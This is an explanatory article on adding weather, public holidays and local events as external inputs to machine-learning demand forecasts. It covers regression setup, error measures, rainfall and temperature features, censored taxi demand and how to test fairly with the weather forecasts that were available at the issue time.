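# Weather, public holidays and local events as inputs to machine-learning demand forecasts

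## What external variables are and when they can improve a forecast

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of something people will want in a coming period, such as taxi rides in the next hour, restaurant orders tomorrow or electricity over the next week. Companies use the estimates to schedule drivers, order stock and run power stations. The simplest methods extrapolate from past demand alone, which often works well because one Friday tends to look like the Friday before. Demand also responds to events such as a downpour, a public holiday or a nearby concert, and a forecasting model can take these as extra inputs. External variables are all inputs other than past demand. Statisticians call them exogenous variables or covariates.

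A delivery company might want to forecast how many orders customers will place each day in one city district. The daily order count is the target, the series to forecast, and the district is the zone, the smallest area with its own forecast. If the company runs its model every evening at 18:00, that is the issue time, and the forecast may not use data from after it. The lead time is the gap between the issue time and the period being forecast. It is a few hours for tomorrow's orders and most of a week for next Monday's. At 18:00 on Monday, that day's order count is still incomplete, so Sunday is the last complete day the model can use.

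### Types of external variable

For forecasting, external variables differ mainly in how much the company knows about them at the issue time. A public holiday is a known-future variable because its value for the forecast day is certain in advance. Rainfall is uncertain, so on Monday evening the company has to work with a prediction of Tuesday's rain. It therefore helps to keep observed weather (what actually happened) apart from the issued weather forecast (the prediction available at the issue time). Past-only variables, such as the number of people who opened the company's app this afternoon, are known only up to the issue time and come with no forecast. Static variables, such as a district's distance from the city centre, stay the same every day. They add nothing to a model of a single district, because the average level of orders already includes their effect, but they become useful when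 one model covers many districts.

| Input | Type | Available at the issue time |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | Known-future | Certain for any date |
| Public holiday | Known-future | Certain, usually years ahead |
| School holiday | Known-future | Certain once the calendar is out |
| The company's own discount campaign | Known-future | Certain once the dates are fixed |
| Concert or match | Known-future | Date and venue after the announcement; attendance only as an estimate |
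| Rainfall | Needs its own forecast | Measurements so far and an issued weather forecast |
| Temperature | Needs its own forecast | Measurements so far and an issued weather forecast |
| App visits | Past-only | Counts up to 18:00 |
| Orders in the neighbouring district | Past-only | Counts up to 18:00 |
| Distance from the city centre | Static | The same value every day |

Forecasting software has much the same division built in. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019), which introduced a widely used neural network, treats static, past and known-future inputs as separate groups. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) define the division formally. The target has values up to time T, the model predicts the next H values, and the external variables can run from time 1 to T + H. The last H entries are filled in for known-future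 variables and missing for past-only ones.

Weather can be either a past or a future covariate. *Forecasting Time Series*, in the documentation of the software library AutoGluon, lists temperature and precipitation as past covariates, while the documentation of another library, Darts, gives weather forecasts as an example of a future covariate. Both are right, because temperature measurements stop at the issue time and weather forecasts extend beyond it. The type therefore depends on the data feed, and the company has to check what each feed would actually have contained at 18:00.

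Some inputs that look useful may have to be left out because their values aren't known when the forecast is made. In *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*, Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026) predicted the next 24 hours of electricity use in a university building in Delft. They dropped counts of the people in the building and cumulative room bookings because both describe activity during the hours they wanted to predict. They also dropped electricity use one hour earlier, which is known only for the first forecast hour, but kept the values from 24 and 168 hours earlier, which are known for all 24 hours.

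### A basic regression

A simple model shows how external variables enter a forecast. It describes the logarithm of demand on day t as a sum:

log yₜ = level + weeklyₜ + yearlyₜ + β₁x₁ₜ + β₂x₂ₜ + … + errorₜ

Here yₜ is the number of orders, the weekly pattern has one value for each day of the week, and the yearly pattern is a smooth curve over the seasons. Each x is an external variable, and each β is a coefficient that the model estimates from past data. More complex models replace the sum with a more flexible function of similar components.

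The model uses the logarithm of orders so that each external variable multiplies demand by some factor. Undoing the logarithm gives orders as exp(level) × exp(weeklyₜ) × exp(yearlyₜ) × exp(β₁x₁ₜ) × …, because sums on the log scale become products on the ordinary scale. Let x₁ equal 1 on a public holiday and 0 otherwise, with a coefficient of −0.30. On a holiday the model multiplies expected orders by exp(−0.30) = 0.74, a fall of 26%, whether the district normally has 100 orders or 1,000. For small coefficients, the percentage change is close to the coefficient, so 0.05 means a rise of 5.1%. If x₂ is rainfall in millimetres with a coefficient of 0.01, then 20 mm of rain raises orders by 22%. On a holiday with 20 mm of rain, the two effects add up to −0.30 + 0.20 = −0.10 on the log scale, a fall of about 10%.

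Very small districts can have days with no orders, and zero has no logarithm, so they need a different model or an adjustment. If the errors are symmetric on the log scale, converting a forecast back with exp gives the median number of orders, which is slightly below the mean.

In *Lift Out, Kick In*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether events change demand by a percentage or by a fixed amount. They compared a model in which event effects add up on the log scale, as above, with a version in which each event adds a fixed amount of demand. They used five datasets, covering ride-hailing, Beijing taxis, supermarket sales, drugstore sales and Seoul bike rentals. The percentage version had the lower average error on all five, by about 14% on the taxi and drugstore data and by less than 1% on the ride-hailing and supermarket data. But when they inserted artificial events that added fixed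 amounts, the fixed-amount version recovered the effects far better. A concert that brings 5,000 visitors into a quiet district may also add a roughly fixed amount, because the visitors' food orders have little to do with how many the residents usually place.

### Measuring forecast error

Finding out whether an extra variable helps requires measuring the forecast's error. The week shown below is from the example district and includes a Thursday concert that the model had no information about.

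| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual orders | 300 | 380 | 400 | 500 | 420 | 2,000 |
| Forecast | 310 | 390 | 380 | 420 | 410 | 1,910 |
| Absolute error | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 130 |
| Squared error | 100 | 100 | 400 | 6,400 | 100 | 7,100 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, here 130 / 5 = 26 orders. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, here √(7,100 / 5) = 37.7 orders. WAPE, which some papers call WMAPE, is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of actual demand, here 130 / 2,000 = 6.5%. This equals the MAE divided by average daily demand (26 / 400). Because WAPE is a percentage, it allows comparisons between a busy district and a quiet one, unlike MAE and RMSE.

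RMSE gives large misses more weight. Thursday accounts for 62% of the absolute error in the table and 90% of the squared error. A forecast that missed by 26 orders every day would have the same MAE and WAPE but an RMSE of 26 instead of 37.7. The choice of error measure therefore affects how useful an event variable looks. If knowing about the concert cut Thursday's error from 80 to 20, MAE would fall by 46% and RMSE by 61%.

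Electricity studies often report a fourth measure, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which averages each period's absolute error as a percentage of actual demand. It is 5.9% here. MAPE is undefined when demand is zero, and periods of very low demand can dominate it, according to *Error measures*, a chapter of an open textbook by Stephan Kolassa, Bahman Rostami-Tabar and Enno Siemsen.

### Conditions for a gain

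An external variable must meet several conditions to reduce these errors. First, demand has to respond to it. A low correlation does not rule this out, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. *Causal models and predictors*, from the same textbook, gives the example of sunscreen at a mountain resort, where skiers buy it in cold weather and hikers buy it in hot weather, but sales are low in between. Temperature and sales are uncorrelated there, but temperature still helps predict sales.

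Even a variable that correlates strongly with demand improves a forecast only if it adds information that past demand does not already contain. Ice cream sales rise and fall with temperature over the year, but they also follow the calendar, so a model that already includes a yearly pattern may gain little from temperature data. The right test is to compare a good model of past demand with the same model after adding the variable.

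The variable's value for the forecast day must also be available at the issue time, or at least be predictable with reasonable accuracy. Rain next Monday may greatly affect that day's orders, but it is no use in a demand forecast issued tonight if the weather forecast for Monday is little better than the seasonal average. The textbook therefore advises starting with variables whose future values are certain.

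Finally, the training data must contain enough examples of each condition or event. Suppose the log of daily orders still has a standard deviation of 0.15 after the model has accounted for everything else. With 50 rainy days in the data, the uncertainty in the estimated rain effect is roughly 0.15 / √50, or 0.02. With three past concerts, the uncertainty in the concert effect is about 0.15 / √3, or 0.09. A true effect of 10% would therefore be clear for rain but hard to distinguish from random variation for concerts.

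Three years of data hold only three Christmas Days, so a model has few examples of each holiday to learn from. Pooling holidays gives it more examples but can obscure the differences between them. Arora and Taylor (2018), in *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days*, point out that the daily pattern of electricity use varies from one French holiday to another. Large models have not solved this problem. *RideBench* (2026), a benchmark based on data from the ride-hailing company DiDi, tested over 30 forecasting methods. Variables with known future values clearly improved forecasts a week ahead, but the models that used them still struggled with holidays and rare large events.

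Adding a variable that fails these conditions can make the forecast worse. A new input changes the estimates of all the other coefficients, and if it is irrelevant or only weakly related to demand, it mostly adds noise. A tiny improvement may also not justify the cost of collecting the data and keeping the feed running.

### What recent demand already shows about the weather

Weather variables most often fail the second condition, because temperature usually changes slowly. If a hot spell has been raising orders all week, this week's order counts already include the increase, and a model that extrapolates from them carries it forward without any weather data. Suppose each extra degree raises orders by 1%, and tomorrow will be one degree warmer than today. A model that starts from today's orders already includes the effect of today's heat, so a perfect temperature forecast would improve its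 prediction by only the 1% that comes from the extra degree.

Taylor (2008), in *An Evaluation of Methods for Very Short-Term Load Forecasting*, tested this on 30 weeks of minute-by-minute electricity demand in Great Britain. One method used only past demand, including its daily and weekly cycles. The other was a simplified version of the grid operator's own method, which used weather forecasts. The history-only method was more accurate up to about four hours ahead, and the weather-based method was more accurate after that. Beyond about an hour ahead, a simple average of the two was more accurate than either, so the weather forecasts added some information that past demand lacked, even at lead times where the weather-based method alone was less accurate. *Classification of load forecasting studies by forecasting problem* (2019), a review of electricity forecasting, puts the useful range of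 history-only methods at about four to six hours. These limits come from electricity demand and probably don't carry over exactly to meals or rides. Still, the delivery company's forecast for tomorrow starts six hours after the issue time and covers the following 24 hours, so the company should not rely on recent orders as a substitute for weather data.

At longer lead times, the seasons can also make temperature redundant. Haben, Giasemidis and colleagues (2018), in *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand*, forecast electricity use up to four days ahead on 100 local supply lines in Bracknell, an English town. Most of the lines served only homes, with an average of 45 homes each. Within a given hour of the day, temperature and demand had an average correlation of −0.47. Yet adding forecast temperature to one of the best models, which already had a yearly pattern, raised its average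 MAPE from 14.64% to 15.36%. In day-ahead forecasts, temperature helped on 7 of the 100 lines. Even the temperatures that actually occurred helped on only 10, so poor weather forecasts do not explain the result. Haben and colleagues conclude that the season was the stronger driver of demand. They are careful about generalising from one town and a test period of under two months in autumn. Air conditioning, which ties demand to heat in many other places, is also rare in Britain.

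External variables helped more in other data. *fev-bench* (2025) compared pretrained forecasting models, which learn from many unrelated series before forecasting a new one, on 42 tasks that included time-varying external variables. With these inputs, Chronos-2's skill score (its improvement over a simple baseline) rose from 40.9% to 47.0%. The score combines results for all kinds of external variables, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from weather.

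The argument from recent demand holds only when conditions change smoothly. If 20 mm of rain will fall tomorrow after a dry week, the order history contains no sign of it. A holiday is worse because it can cause two errors in a model that uses only past orders. The model misses the fall in orders on the day, and may then carry that fall into its forecast for the next day or for the same weekday a week later. A one-off concert can cause the same errors in the other direction. Taylor deliberately left this problem out of his comparison by replacing bank holidays in the data with the average of the neighbouring weeks and excluding the one in the test period from the scores. The grid operator also prepared its forecasts for such days separately, without its automatic system.

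An overall average can hide that external variables improve forecasts on some days and worsen them on others. Vasulkar and colleagues forecast the Delft building's electricity use on 57 test days with the pretrained model TimesFM 3.0, once from past use alone and once with 30 added inputs covering the calendar, opening hours, observed weather and earlier consumption. With the added inputs, overall MAE changed only from 20.01 to 19.97 kWh, but RMSE fell from 53.74 to 39.47 kWh on the 11 holidays and rose from 23.00 to 26.00 kWh on workdays. The calendar and opening hours are the most likely source of the holiday gain, but because all the inputs were added together, the effect of the holiday indicator alone is unknown. In ride-hailing, Zhu and colleagues also found larger gains around events. Their event model cut MAE by 1.75% when neither the recent past nor the forecast period contained an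 event, by 3.39% when only the forecast period did, and by 6.25% when both did.

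## Turning rainfall, temperature and other weather into model inputs

Weather data usually come as hourly values, but the delivery company in the example forecasts one order count per day, so it has to reduce 24 rainfall values to one or two numbers. The simplest is the daily total in millimetres. A wet/dry indicator equals 1 when the total reaches some minimum, often 1 mm, and 0 otherwise. Intensity classes such as light, moderate and heavy rain can each have an indicator, so the model can estimate their effects separately. The company can also count the hours with rain, or add up only the rain that falls while people are ordering.

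The choice matters because the same daily total of rain can affect customers very differently. The three invented days below each have 12 mm of rain, and the company takes orders from 11:00 to 22:00.

| Input | Cloudburst, 03:00–04:00 | Steady rain, 10:00–22:00 | Cloudburst, 18:00–19:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily total | 12 mm | 12 mm | 12 mm |
| Wet/dry indicator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours with rain | 1 | 12 | 1 |
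| Heaviest hour | 12 mm | 1 mm | 12 mm |
| Rain during ordering hours | 0 mm | 11 mm | 12 mm |

The total and the indicator are the same on all three days, although the night-time cloudburst probably didn't affect dinner orders. Counting only the rain that falls during ordering hours would exclude the cloudburst. *Forecasting Visitor Demand from Open AI-Camera Counts and Weather* (Khanzada, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts only the rain during busy hours at three tourist sites in Japan. A day of drizzle and an evening downpour can still have the same total, so the company might add rainfall in the heaviest hour as a second input. Snow needs its own input because 10 mm of water can fall as roughly 10 cm of snow, which disrupts travel far more than 10 mm of rain.

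### Many dry days and a few very wet ones

Rainfall data consist mostly of zeros, with some small values and a few very large ones. Suppose 65 of 100 days are dry, 30 have 4 mm of rain, four have 20 mm and one has 60 mm. In a simple regression on rainfall, each day's weight in the estimated slope is proportional to the square of the distance between its rainfall and the average. The average is 2.6 mm, so the 60 mm day has 66% of the total weight. If the company's app failed that day, the lost orders would appear in the model as an effect of rain.

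Taking the logarithm of rainfall shrinks the gap between large values. Since zero has no logarithm, the usual form is log(1 + rain), which cuts the weight of the 60 mm day to 13%. Capping rainfall at 20 mm instead cuts that weight to 16%. Transforming rainfall is a separate decision from taking the logarithm of demand. Khanzada and colleagues, for example, use the logarithm of visitor counts but leave rainfall in millimetres.

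These transformations also change what the model assumes about light and heavy rain. Suppose a bike-rental company models the log of daily rentals and estimates a coefficient of −0.02 per millimetre of rain. Then 10 mm of rain multiplies expected rentals by exp(−0.02 × 10) = 0.82, a fall of 18%. Another 10 mm multiplies them by 0.82 again, for a total fall of 33%, while 2 mm reduces them by 4%.

In a threshold model, rain has no effect below a certain amount and a fixed effect above it. With a threshold of 5 mm and a coefficient of −0.2, rentals stay at their usual level with 2 mm of rain and fall to 0.82 of that level with either 10 mm or 20 mm. The table compares five versions, with coefficients chosen so that each gives 0.82 at 10 mm.

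| Rain input | 2 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm | 60 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetres | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Millimetres, capped at 20 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| log(1 + millimetres) | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Wet/dry indicator, from 1 mm | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Threshold at 5 mm | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The versions differ most at 60 mm, where the company has the least data to choose between them. Plotting average rentals for several bands of rainfall will show whether drizzle has any effect and whether the effect of rain levels off. Thresholds also have a practical weakness, because a change in predicted rain from 4.9 to 5.1 mm moves the demand forecast by 18%, even though cyclists would not notice the difference.

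More complex models are also less reliable in wet periods when these are rare. In *Probabilistic Bike-Sharing Demand Forecasting under Changing Weather and Seasonal Regimes*, Xin (2026) used a simplified Temporal Fusion Transformer to forecast hourly bike rentals as a range meant to contain the actual number 80% of the time. In Seoul, where the data give rain and snow as measured amounts, the range contained the actual number in 82% of dry, non-holiday hours but only 68% of hours with rain or snow. In Washington, where the data give only weather classes, the figures were 73% and 59%. Seoul's shortfall may be partly because Xin trained the model on winter and spring and tested it on summer and autumn.

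### Heating and cooling degree days

People use more electricity in cold weather to heat buildings and in hot weather to cool them. A single temperature coefficient cannot describe both effects, because it makes demand either rise or fall over the whole temperature range. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia, 2026) describes demand on the main Texas grid with two curves that meet near 18.5 °C. Its formulas give about 51,000 MW at 0 °C, 38,000 MW at 18.5 °C and 69,000 MW at 35 °C.

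Degree days split temperature into two inputs, one for cold and one for heat:

heating degree days = max(0, heating base − T)

cooling degree days = max(0, T − cooling base)

T is the day's mean temperature, and each base is the temperature at which heating or cooling starts. Each input has its own coefficient, so an extra degree of heat can have a larger effect than an extra degree of cold.

Base temperatures vary. The US National Weather Service's *Heating and Cooling Degree Days* uses 65 °F (18.3 °C) for both heating and cooling, and averages the day's high and low to get the mean temperature. A day with a high of 90 °F and a low of 66 °F has a mean of 78 °F, which gives 13 cooling degree days. Eurostat (2024), the EU's statistical office, counts 18 − T heating degree days when the day's mean temperature, T, is 15 °C or lower, and T − 21 cooling degree days when it is 24 °C or higher.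 *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) uses bases of 18 and 24 °C for homes in Erbil, Iraq.

| Mean temperature | National Weather Service | Eurostat | Neupane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 6.3 heating | 6 heating | 6 heating |
| 16 °C | 2.3 heating | 0 | 2 heating |
| 20 °C | 1.7 cooling | 0 | 0 |
| 26 °C | 7.7 cooling | 5 cooling | 2 cooling |

Eurostat's version works well for comparing countries and years, but in a forecast it makes predicted demand jump after a tiny change in temperature, because it gives 3 heating degree days at 15.0 °C and none at 15.1 °C. A forecaster can instead try several pairs of base temperatures in the continuous formulas and keep the pair with the lowest error on data the model has not seen.

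Daily mean temperatures can also miss heating and cooling demand. A day with a low of 10 °C at night and a high of 26 °C in the afternoon may have a mean of 18 °C and almost no degree days, even though some people use both heating and air conditioning. Hourly models avoid this by applying the same formulas to each hour's temperature. The way demand responds to temperature can also change over the day. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, 2025) found that the temperature at which electricity demand starts to rise differs from hour to hour.

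An interaction is an input that multiplies two others, so that the effect of one can depend on the other. *Explainability-Driven Feature Engineering for Mid-Term Electricity Load Forecasting in ERCOT's SCENT Region* (2025), a study of part of Texas, multiplies cooling degree days by the hour of the day. In a linear model, that would make the effect of heat grow steadily until 23:00 and then drop at midnight. A separate coefficient for each hour is safer if there is enough data to estimate all 24.

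Some places lack the two-sided pattern. In Neupane's data from 38 homes, average metered use fell from about 29 kWh a day at 5 °C to 17 kWh at 40 °C, and didn't rise in hot weather. Neupane suggests that private generators, which the meters don't cover, may power much of the cooling, or that people use evaporative coolers, which need little electricity. The weather data are also suspect. On 68% of dates, at least one temperature value exactly matches the value on two or more other dates, which suggests that someone filled gaps by copying a year of readings. Still, the homes used 27% more than their average in January and 22% less in July, so the evidence for a winter peak doesn't depend on the temperature data. It is worth plotting demand against temperature, and checking the weather record for repeats, before adding cooling degree days.

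Other weather variables matter less on ordinary days. Abubakkar and colleagues ranked inputs by how strongly each one affected their model's predictions of Texas demand. In extreme events, air temperature rose to first, wind speed from seventh to fourth, and precipitation from eighth to sixth. These rankings do not prove that wind or rain data made the predictions more accurate.

### Smoothed temperature

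Buildings warm and cool slowly. After a sudden cold night, walls and furniture still hold heat from the day before, so heating demand keeps rising for hours after the temperature has stopped falling. Keisler and Brégère (2024), in *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting*, describe the standard remedy, exponential smoothing:

smoothed temperatureₜ = (1 − α) × temperatureₜ + α × smoothed temperatureₜ₋₁

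The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and higher values give past temperatures more weight. Suppose the temperature has been 20 °C for days, then drops to 10 °C and stays there. With hourly data and α = 0.95, the smoothed temperature is 19.5 °C after one hour, 15.4 °C after 12 hours and 12.9 °C after 24. The model can use the smoothed temperature alongside the current one, because some demand responds immediately to temperature changes.

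To forecast French electricity demand, Keisler and Brégère let an automated search choose between this formula and recurrent neural networks, which can learn more general kinds of memory. The search evaluated more than 2,000 networks and stopped using recurrent layers for smoothing after about the first 200. The formula has only one parameter to learn, which probably helped.

*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) measured how much memory of past weather improves day-ahead forecasts for New England and for PJM, a grid operator in the eastern US. The method computes heating and cooling degree-hours before smoothing them, so that a cool night does not cancel out a hot afternoon. It combines many smoothing rates because a region has both light buildings that cool quickly and heavy ones that cool slowly. In New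 England, the fitted heating formula put 8.6% of its weight on weather more than a week old.

| Temperature memory | MAPE, New England | MAPE, PJM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.09% | 2.74% |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.58% | 2.16% |
| Mixture of smoothing rates | 1.53% | 2.13% |

Ordinary exponential smoothing gave more than 90% of the improvement in both regions, so most forecasters can skip the mixture. The tests used observed temperatures, and the gain may be smaller with weather forecasts.

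### Departure from the seasonal normal

For some services, demand depends on whether the weather is unusual for the time of year. An 18 °C day may draw people to café terraces in March, when it feels warm, but keep them at home in July, when it feels cool. The input is then the temperature minus its normal value for that date, such as the average for the surrounding two weeks over the previous ten years. If the normal is 10 °C in March and 24 °C in July, the inputs are +8 and −6. The average should include only years before the forecast period, or it will contain information from after the forecast was issued.

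Replacing temperature with its departure from the seasonal normal makes almost no difference in a linear model that already has a flexible yearly pattern. Temperature is the normal plus the departure, and the yearly pattern can absorb the effect of the normal. Departures are more useful when one model covers cities with different climates, since 25 °C is ordinary in Seville and hot in Bergen. They are a poor replacement for degree days in electricity forecasting. Five degrees above normal reduces heating in January and increases cooling in July, so a single coefficient would have to be negative in winter and positive in summer.

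### Delayed effects and days off

Rain can move demand to another day. If Saturday is wet, some people who planned to rent a bike will do so on Sunday instead. To allow for this, the bike-rental company can add the previous day's rain as an input. If that input's coefficient is +0.005 per millimetre, 20 mm of rain on Saturday raises Sunday's expected rentals by 11%.

Yesterday's rain is also a useful input when nobody postpones a rental. If rain reduces rentals on Saturday, a model that uses recent rentals may forecast too few for a dry Sunday. Including Saturday's rain helps the model avoid this error, which a holiday can also cause.

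Rain may also have a different effect on days off, when more trips are optional. An interaction handles this:

β₁ × rain + β₂ × (rain × day off)

Here "day off" equals 1 on weekends and holidays and 0 otherwise. With β₁ = −0.01 and β₂ = −0.02, 10 mm of rain multiplies rentals by exp(−0.1) = 0.90 on a workday and by exp(−0.3) = 0.74 on a day off. Estimating separate effects for workdays and days off leaves the model with fewer examples for each. If it rains on one day in three and a year has 115 days off, one year of data contains only about 38 rainy days off.

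The direction of the difference is not always obvious in advance. *Inferring demand from partially observed data* (Oleyaei-Motlagh and Vela, 2019) compares morning pickups by New York's yellow taxis in rain and dry weather in 2013. The paper reports a smaller increase at weekends than on weekdays in its analysis, but higher weekend demand in its conclusion, so the result is unclear.

### Services that gain and lose from rain

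The sign of the rain coefficient depends on the service. Khanzada and colleagues found that 10 mm of rain was associated with 37% fewer vehicles at a mountain-top park but only 3% fewer people at a railway station. Xin's results for Seoul are consistent with a fall in bike rentals when it rains. One model's average error was 180 bikes an hour in dry, non-holiday hours and 117 in wet ones, and errors would be smaller if there were fewer rentals to predict. Rain can increase demand for taxis and ride-hailing, because some people who would have walked or cycled want a car instead. Oleyaei-Motlagh and Vela found more taxi pickups in the rain, many of them for short trips. A company with several services should therefore estimate a separate rain effect for each.

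### Demand and completed trips

Taxi records show completed trips, which can be fewer than the trips people wanted. Suppose that in a dry hour 900 people want a taxi and the available taxis can serve 1,000, so there are 900 trips. In a wet hour 1,300 people want one, but slower traffic limits the taxis to 950 trips. Demand has risen by 44% and completed trips by under 6%. A model trained on completed trips would learn the smaller figure and underestimate how many extra drivers a taxi company needs.

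Regulation fixed the number of licensed cabs in New York at about 13,000, so supply could grow little when it rained. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, sets out two explanations for the shortage of taxis in the rain. The older is that demand rises and supply can't respond quickly enough. The newer is that drivers aim for a fixed daily income and go home once they reach it, which happens sooner when business is good. A driver with a target of $240 would stop after eight hours at $30 an hour but after six at $40. Using all New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013, Farber found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, which is evidence against the income-target explanation. Drivers may still stop early in the rain for other reasons, such as difficult driving conditions.

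Oleyaei-Motlagh and Vela tried to infer demand from the time taxis spent empty and from pickups and income per driver. They had to reconstruct supply from trip records, treating a driver's consecutive trips as one shift unless the gap exceeded eight hours. This misses any time a driver spent looking for the first passenger of a shift. Pickups per driver rose in the rain, but that alone doesn't prove that demand rose, because they would also rise if fewer taxis served the same number of passengers.

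*Demand, Supply, and Performance of Street-Hail Taxi* (2019) estimates taxi demand and supply separately for central Manhattan on spring mornings between 8:00 and 9:00. There were 0.6% fewer trips in 2011 than in 2012, with demand almost the same and supply 3.8% lower. In 2013, trips were 2% below the 2012 level, this time because demand had fallen by 2%. A model trained only on trip counts would treat both differences as changes in demand.

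A ride-hailing company can avoid much of the problem by forecasting requests, including those that no driver accepted. Request counts still leave out people who closed the app after seeing a high price or a long wait. If only completed trips are available, the company can mark the hours when nearly every car was busy and treat the trip counts from those hours as a minimum for demand. Shops have the same problem when they sell out of umbrellas on a wet day, because recorded sales can't exceed the number in stock.

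## Using the weather forecast that was available at the time

If a company tests a demand model on past data using the observed weather for the forecast days, the test overstates how much the weather data will help in daily use. The test treats weather forecasts as perfect, but at 18:00 on Monday the delivery company has only a prediction of Tuesday's rain. Companies may be tempted to use observed weather because the records are free and go back decades.

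Suppose the weather forecast for Tuesday is 2 mm of rain and 15 mm falls. In a test with observed weather, the model receives the 15 mm and adjusts its order forecast, but in real use it would have received the 2 mm and missed the change. False alarms do more damage, because if the weather forecast is 15 mm and the day stays dry, the weather input makes the order forecast worse than it would be without weather data.

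Running the same test without weather, with issued weather forecasts and with observed weather measures the overstatement. Ludwig, Arora and Taylor (2022) did this for midday electricity demand in Great Britain in 2017 in *Probabilistic Load Forecasting Using Post-Processed Weather Ensemble Predictions*. The table gives the MAPE for each run.

| Weather given to the model | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 6 days ahead |
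|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.71% | 6.85% | 6.87% |
| Issued forecasts, after statistical correction | 5.01% | 5.05% | 5.30% |
| Observed | 4.53% | 4.44% | 4.42% |

For demand forecasts made one day ahead, using observed weather cuts the error by 2.18 points. Using the weather forecasts issued at the time cuts it by 1.70 points, or 78% as much. Six days ahead, the issued forecasts provide 64% of the reduction that observed weather does. Testing with observed weather also hides the effect of lead time, making six-day demand forecasts look slightly more accurate than one-day ones.

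In Munich, using forecasts increased the error less. Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, predicted a small district heating network's heat demand over the next 24 hours. On 208 days between June and December 2024, replacing measured temperatures with forecast ones raised the RMSE by 7.4% for one pretrained model and 10.1% for the other. The temperature forecasts were later reruns for past dates from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), not the forecasts it issued at the time, so the increase may differ in live use.

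If a demand model is about as accurate with issued weather forecasts as with observed weather, either the weather forecasts are good or weather adds little to the model. Testing a version without weather helps distinguish the two explanations. In Haben and colleagues' Bracknell study of local electricity lines, temperature forecasts became over 80% less accurate between one and four days ahead, but the demand forecasts lost much less accuracy because temperature added almost nothing to the models.

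Observed weather data also has to be accurate. Neupane added observed weather to seven models of household electricity use in Erbil, and all seven became less accurate. The weather record contained repeated values, so the result probably reflects bad data and can't show how much accurate data would have helped.

### Replaying past weather forecasts

A test needs an archive of past weather forecasts to reproduce what the delivery company would have known. Weather services run their models several times a day, and each run covers the coming week or two. The archives differ in which parts of those runs they keep. *Free Weather API*, a page from the weather data service Open-Meteo, lists four historical datasets.

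| Dataset | Contents | Starts in | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 reanalysis | A reconstruction of past weather | 1940 | Observed weather |
| Historical Forecast | The most recent values from successive runs, joined together | 2021 | A close approximation to observed weather |
| Previous Runs | Forecasts made a fixed 1 to 7 days ahead | January 2024 | Measuring how error grows with lead time |
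| Single Runs | Each complete run, by its start time | March 2024 for ECMWF | Replaying a past issue time |

The Historical Forecast archive is the easiest to misuse. Its values come from a forecasting model, but those for Tuesday afternoon come mostly from runs that started on Tuesday. Open-Meteo's *Historical Forecast API* recommends the archive as the most accurate picture of past conditions, which makes it a poor substitute for the forecast the company had on Monday.

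Fixed lead times can leak information too. Open-Meteo's *Weather forecasts from previous model runs* explains that a one-day offset in the Previous Runs archive means a forecast from 24 hours earlier. The value for 21:00 on Tuesday was therefore forecast at 21:00 on Monday, three hours after the delivery company issued its order forecast. A two-day offset would avoid this leak, but the weather forecast would be older than necessary.

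Using complete runs avoids both problems. For each past Monday, the company takes the latest run it could have downloaded by 18:00 and adds up the predicted rain for Tuesday's ordering hours, as it does with measured rain. Archives label runs by start time, and a run takes hours to compute and publish, so one that started at 17:00 would not have been ready by 18:00. Spoek and colleagues left a wide margin by using the run from 12:00 UTC for heat forecasts that began around midnight.

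Open-Meteo's *Single Runs API* has data for most weather models other than ECMWF's only from April 2026. A company that expects to use weather data should therefore start saving its daily weather feed now and record when each download was made, even if it has no demand model yet.

### Training on observed weather or on past forecasts

A fair test of a demand model uses, for the test days, the weather forecasts that were available at the time. For the training data, the company can choose separately whether to estimate the effect of rain from measured rain or from forecast rain.

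The two choices give different coefficients. Let w be the actual temperature, measured as a departure from the seasonal normal, and let f be the forecast of it. If the log of demand rises by β for each degree of w, a regression that uses f instead will estimate, given enough data:

β_f = β × cov(w, f) / var(f)

The fraction is the slope from a regression of actual temperature on forecast temperature. If days forecast to be 5 °C above normal turn out to be 4 °C above normal on average, the slope is 0.8. The formula assumes that errors in the weather forecast are unrelated to anything else that affects demand.

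If β is 0.02 and the slope is 0.95 one day ahead and 0.5 six days ahead, a model trained on past forecasts has coefficients of 0.019 and 0.010. A forecast of 5 °C above normal raises expected demand in this model by 10% one day ahead and by 5% six days ahead. A model trained on observed temperatures would add 10.5% in both cases, which is too much at six days because the temperature is, on average, only half as far above normal as forecast.

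The coefficient on a wet/dry indicator shrinks in the same way. If rain falls on 60% of the days with a wet forecast and 20% of those with a dry one, the coefficient shrinks to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 of its original size. But coefficients don't always shrink. An average over many weather runs already stays closer to normal conditions at long lead times, so its slope can stay close to 1. Some people also cancel a Saturday trip on Thursday because of the forecast itself, which could make the forecast a stronger predictor than the formula implies.

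| | Trained on observed weather | Trained on past weather forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients describe | The response to actual weather | The response to one forecast source at one lead time |
| Models needed | One for all lead times | Usually one per lead time |
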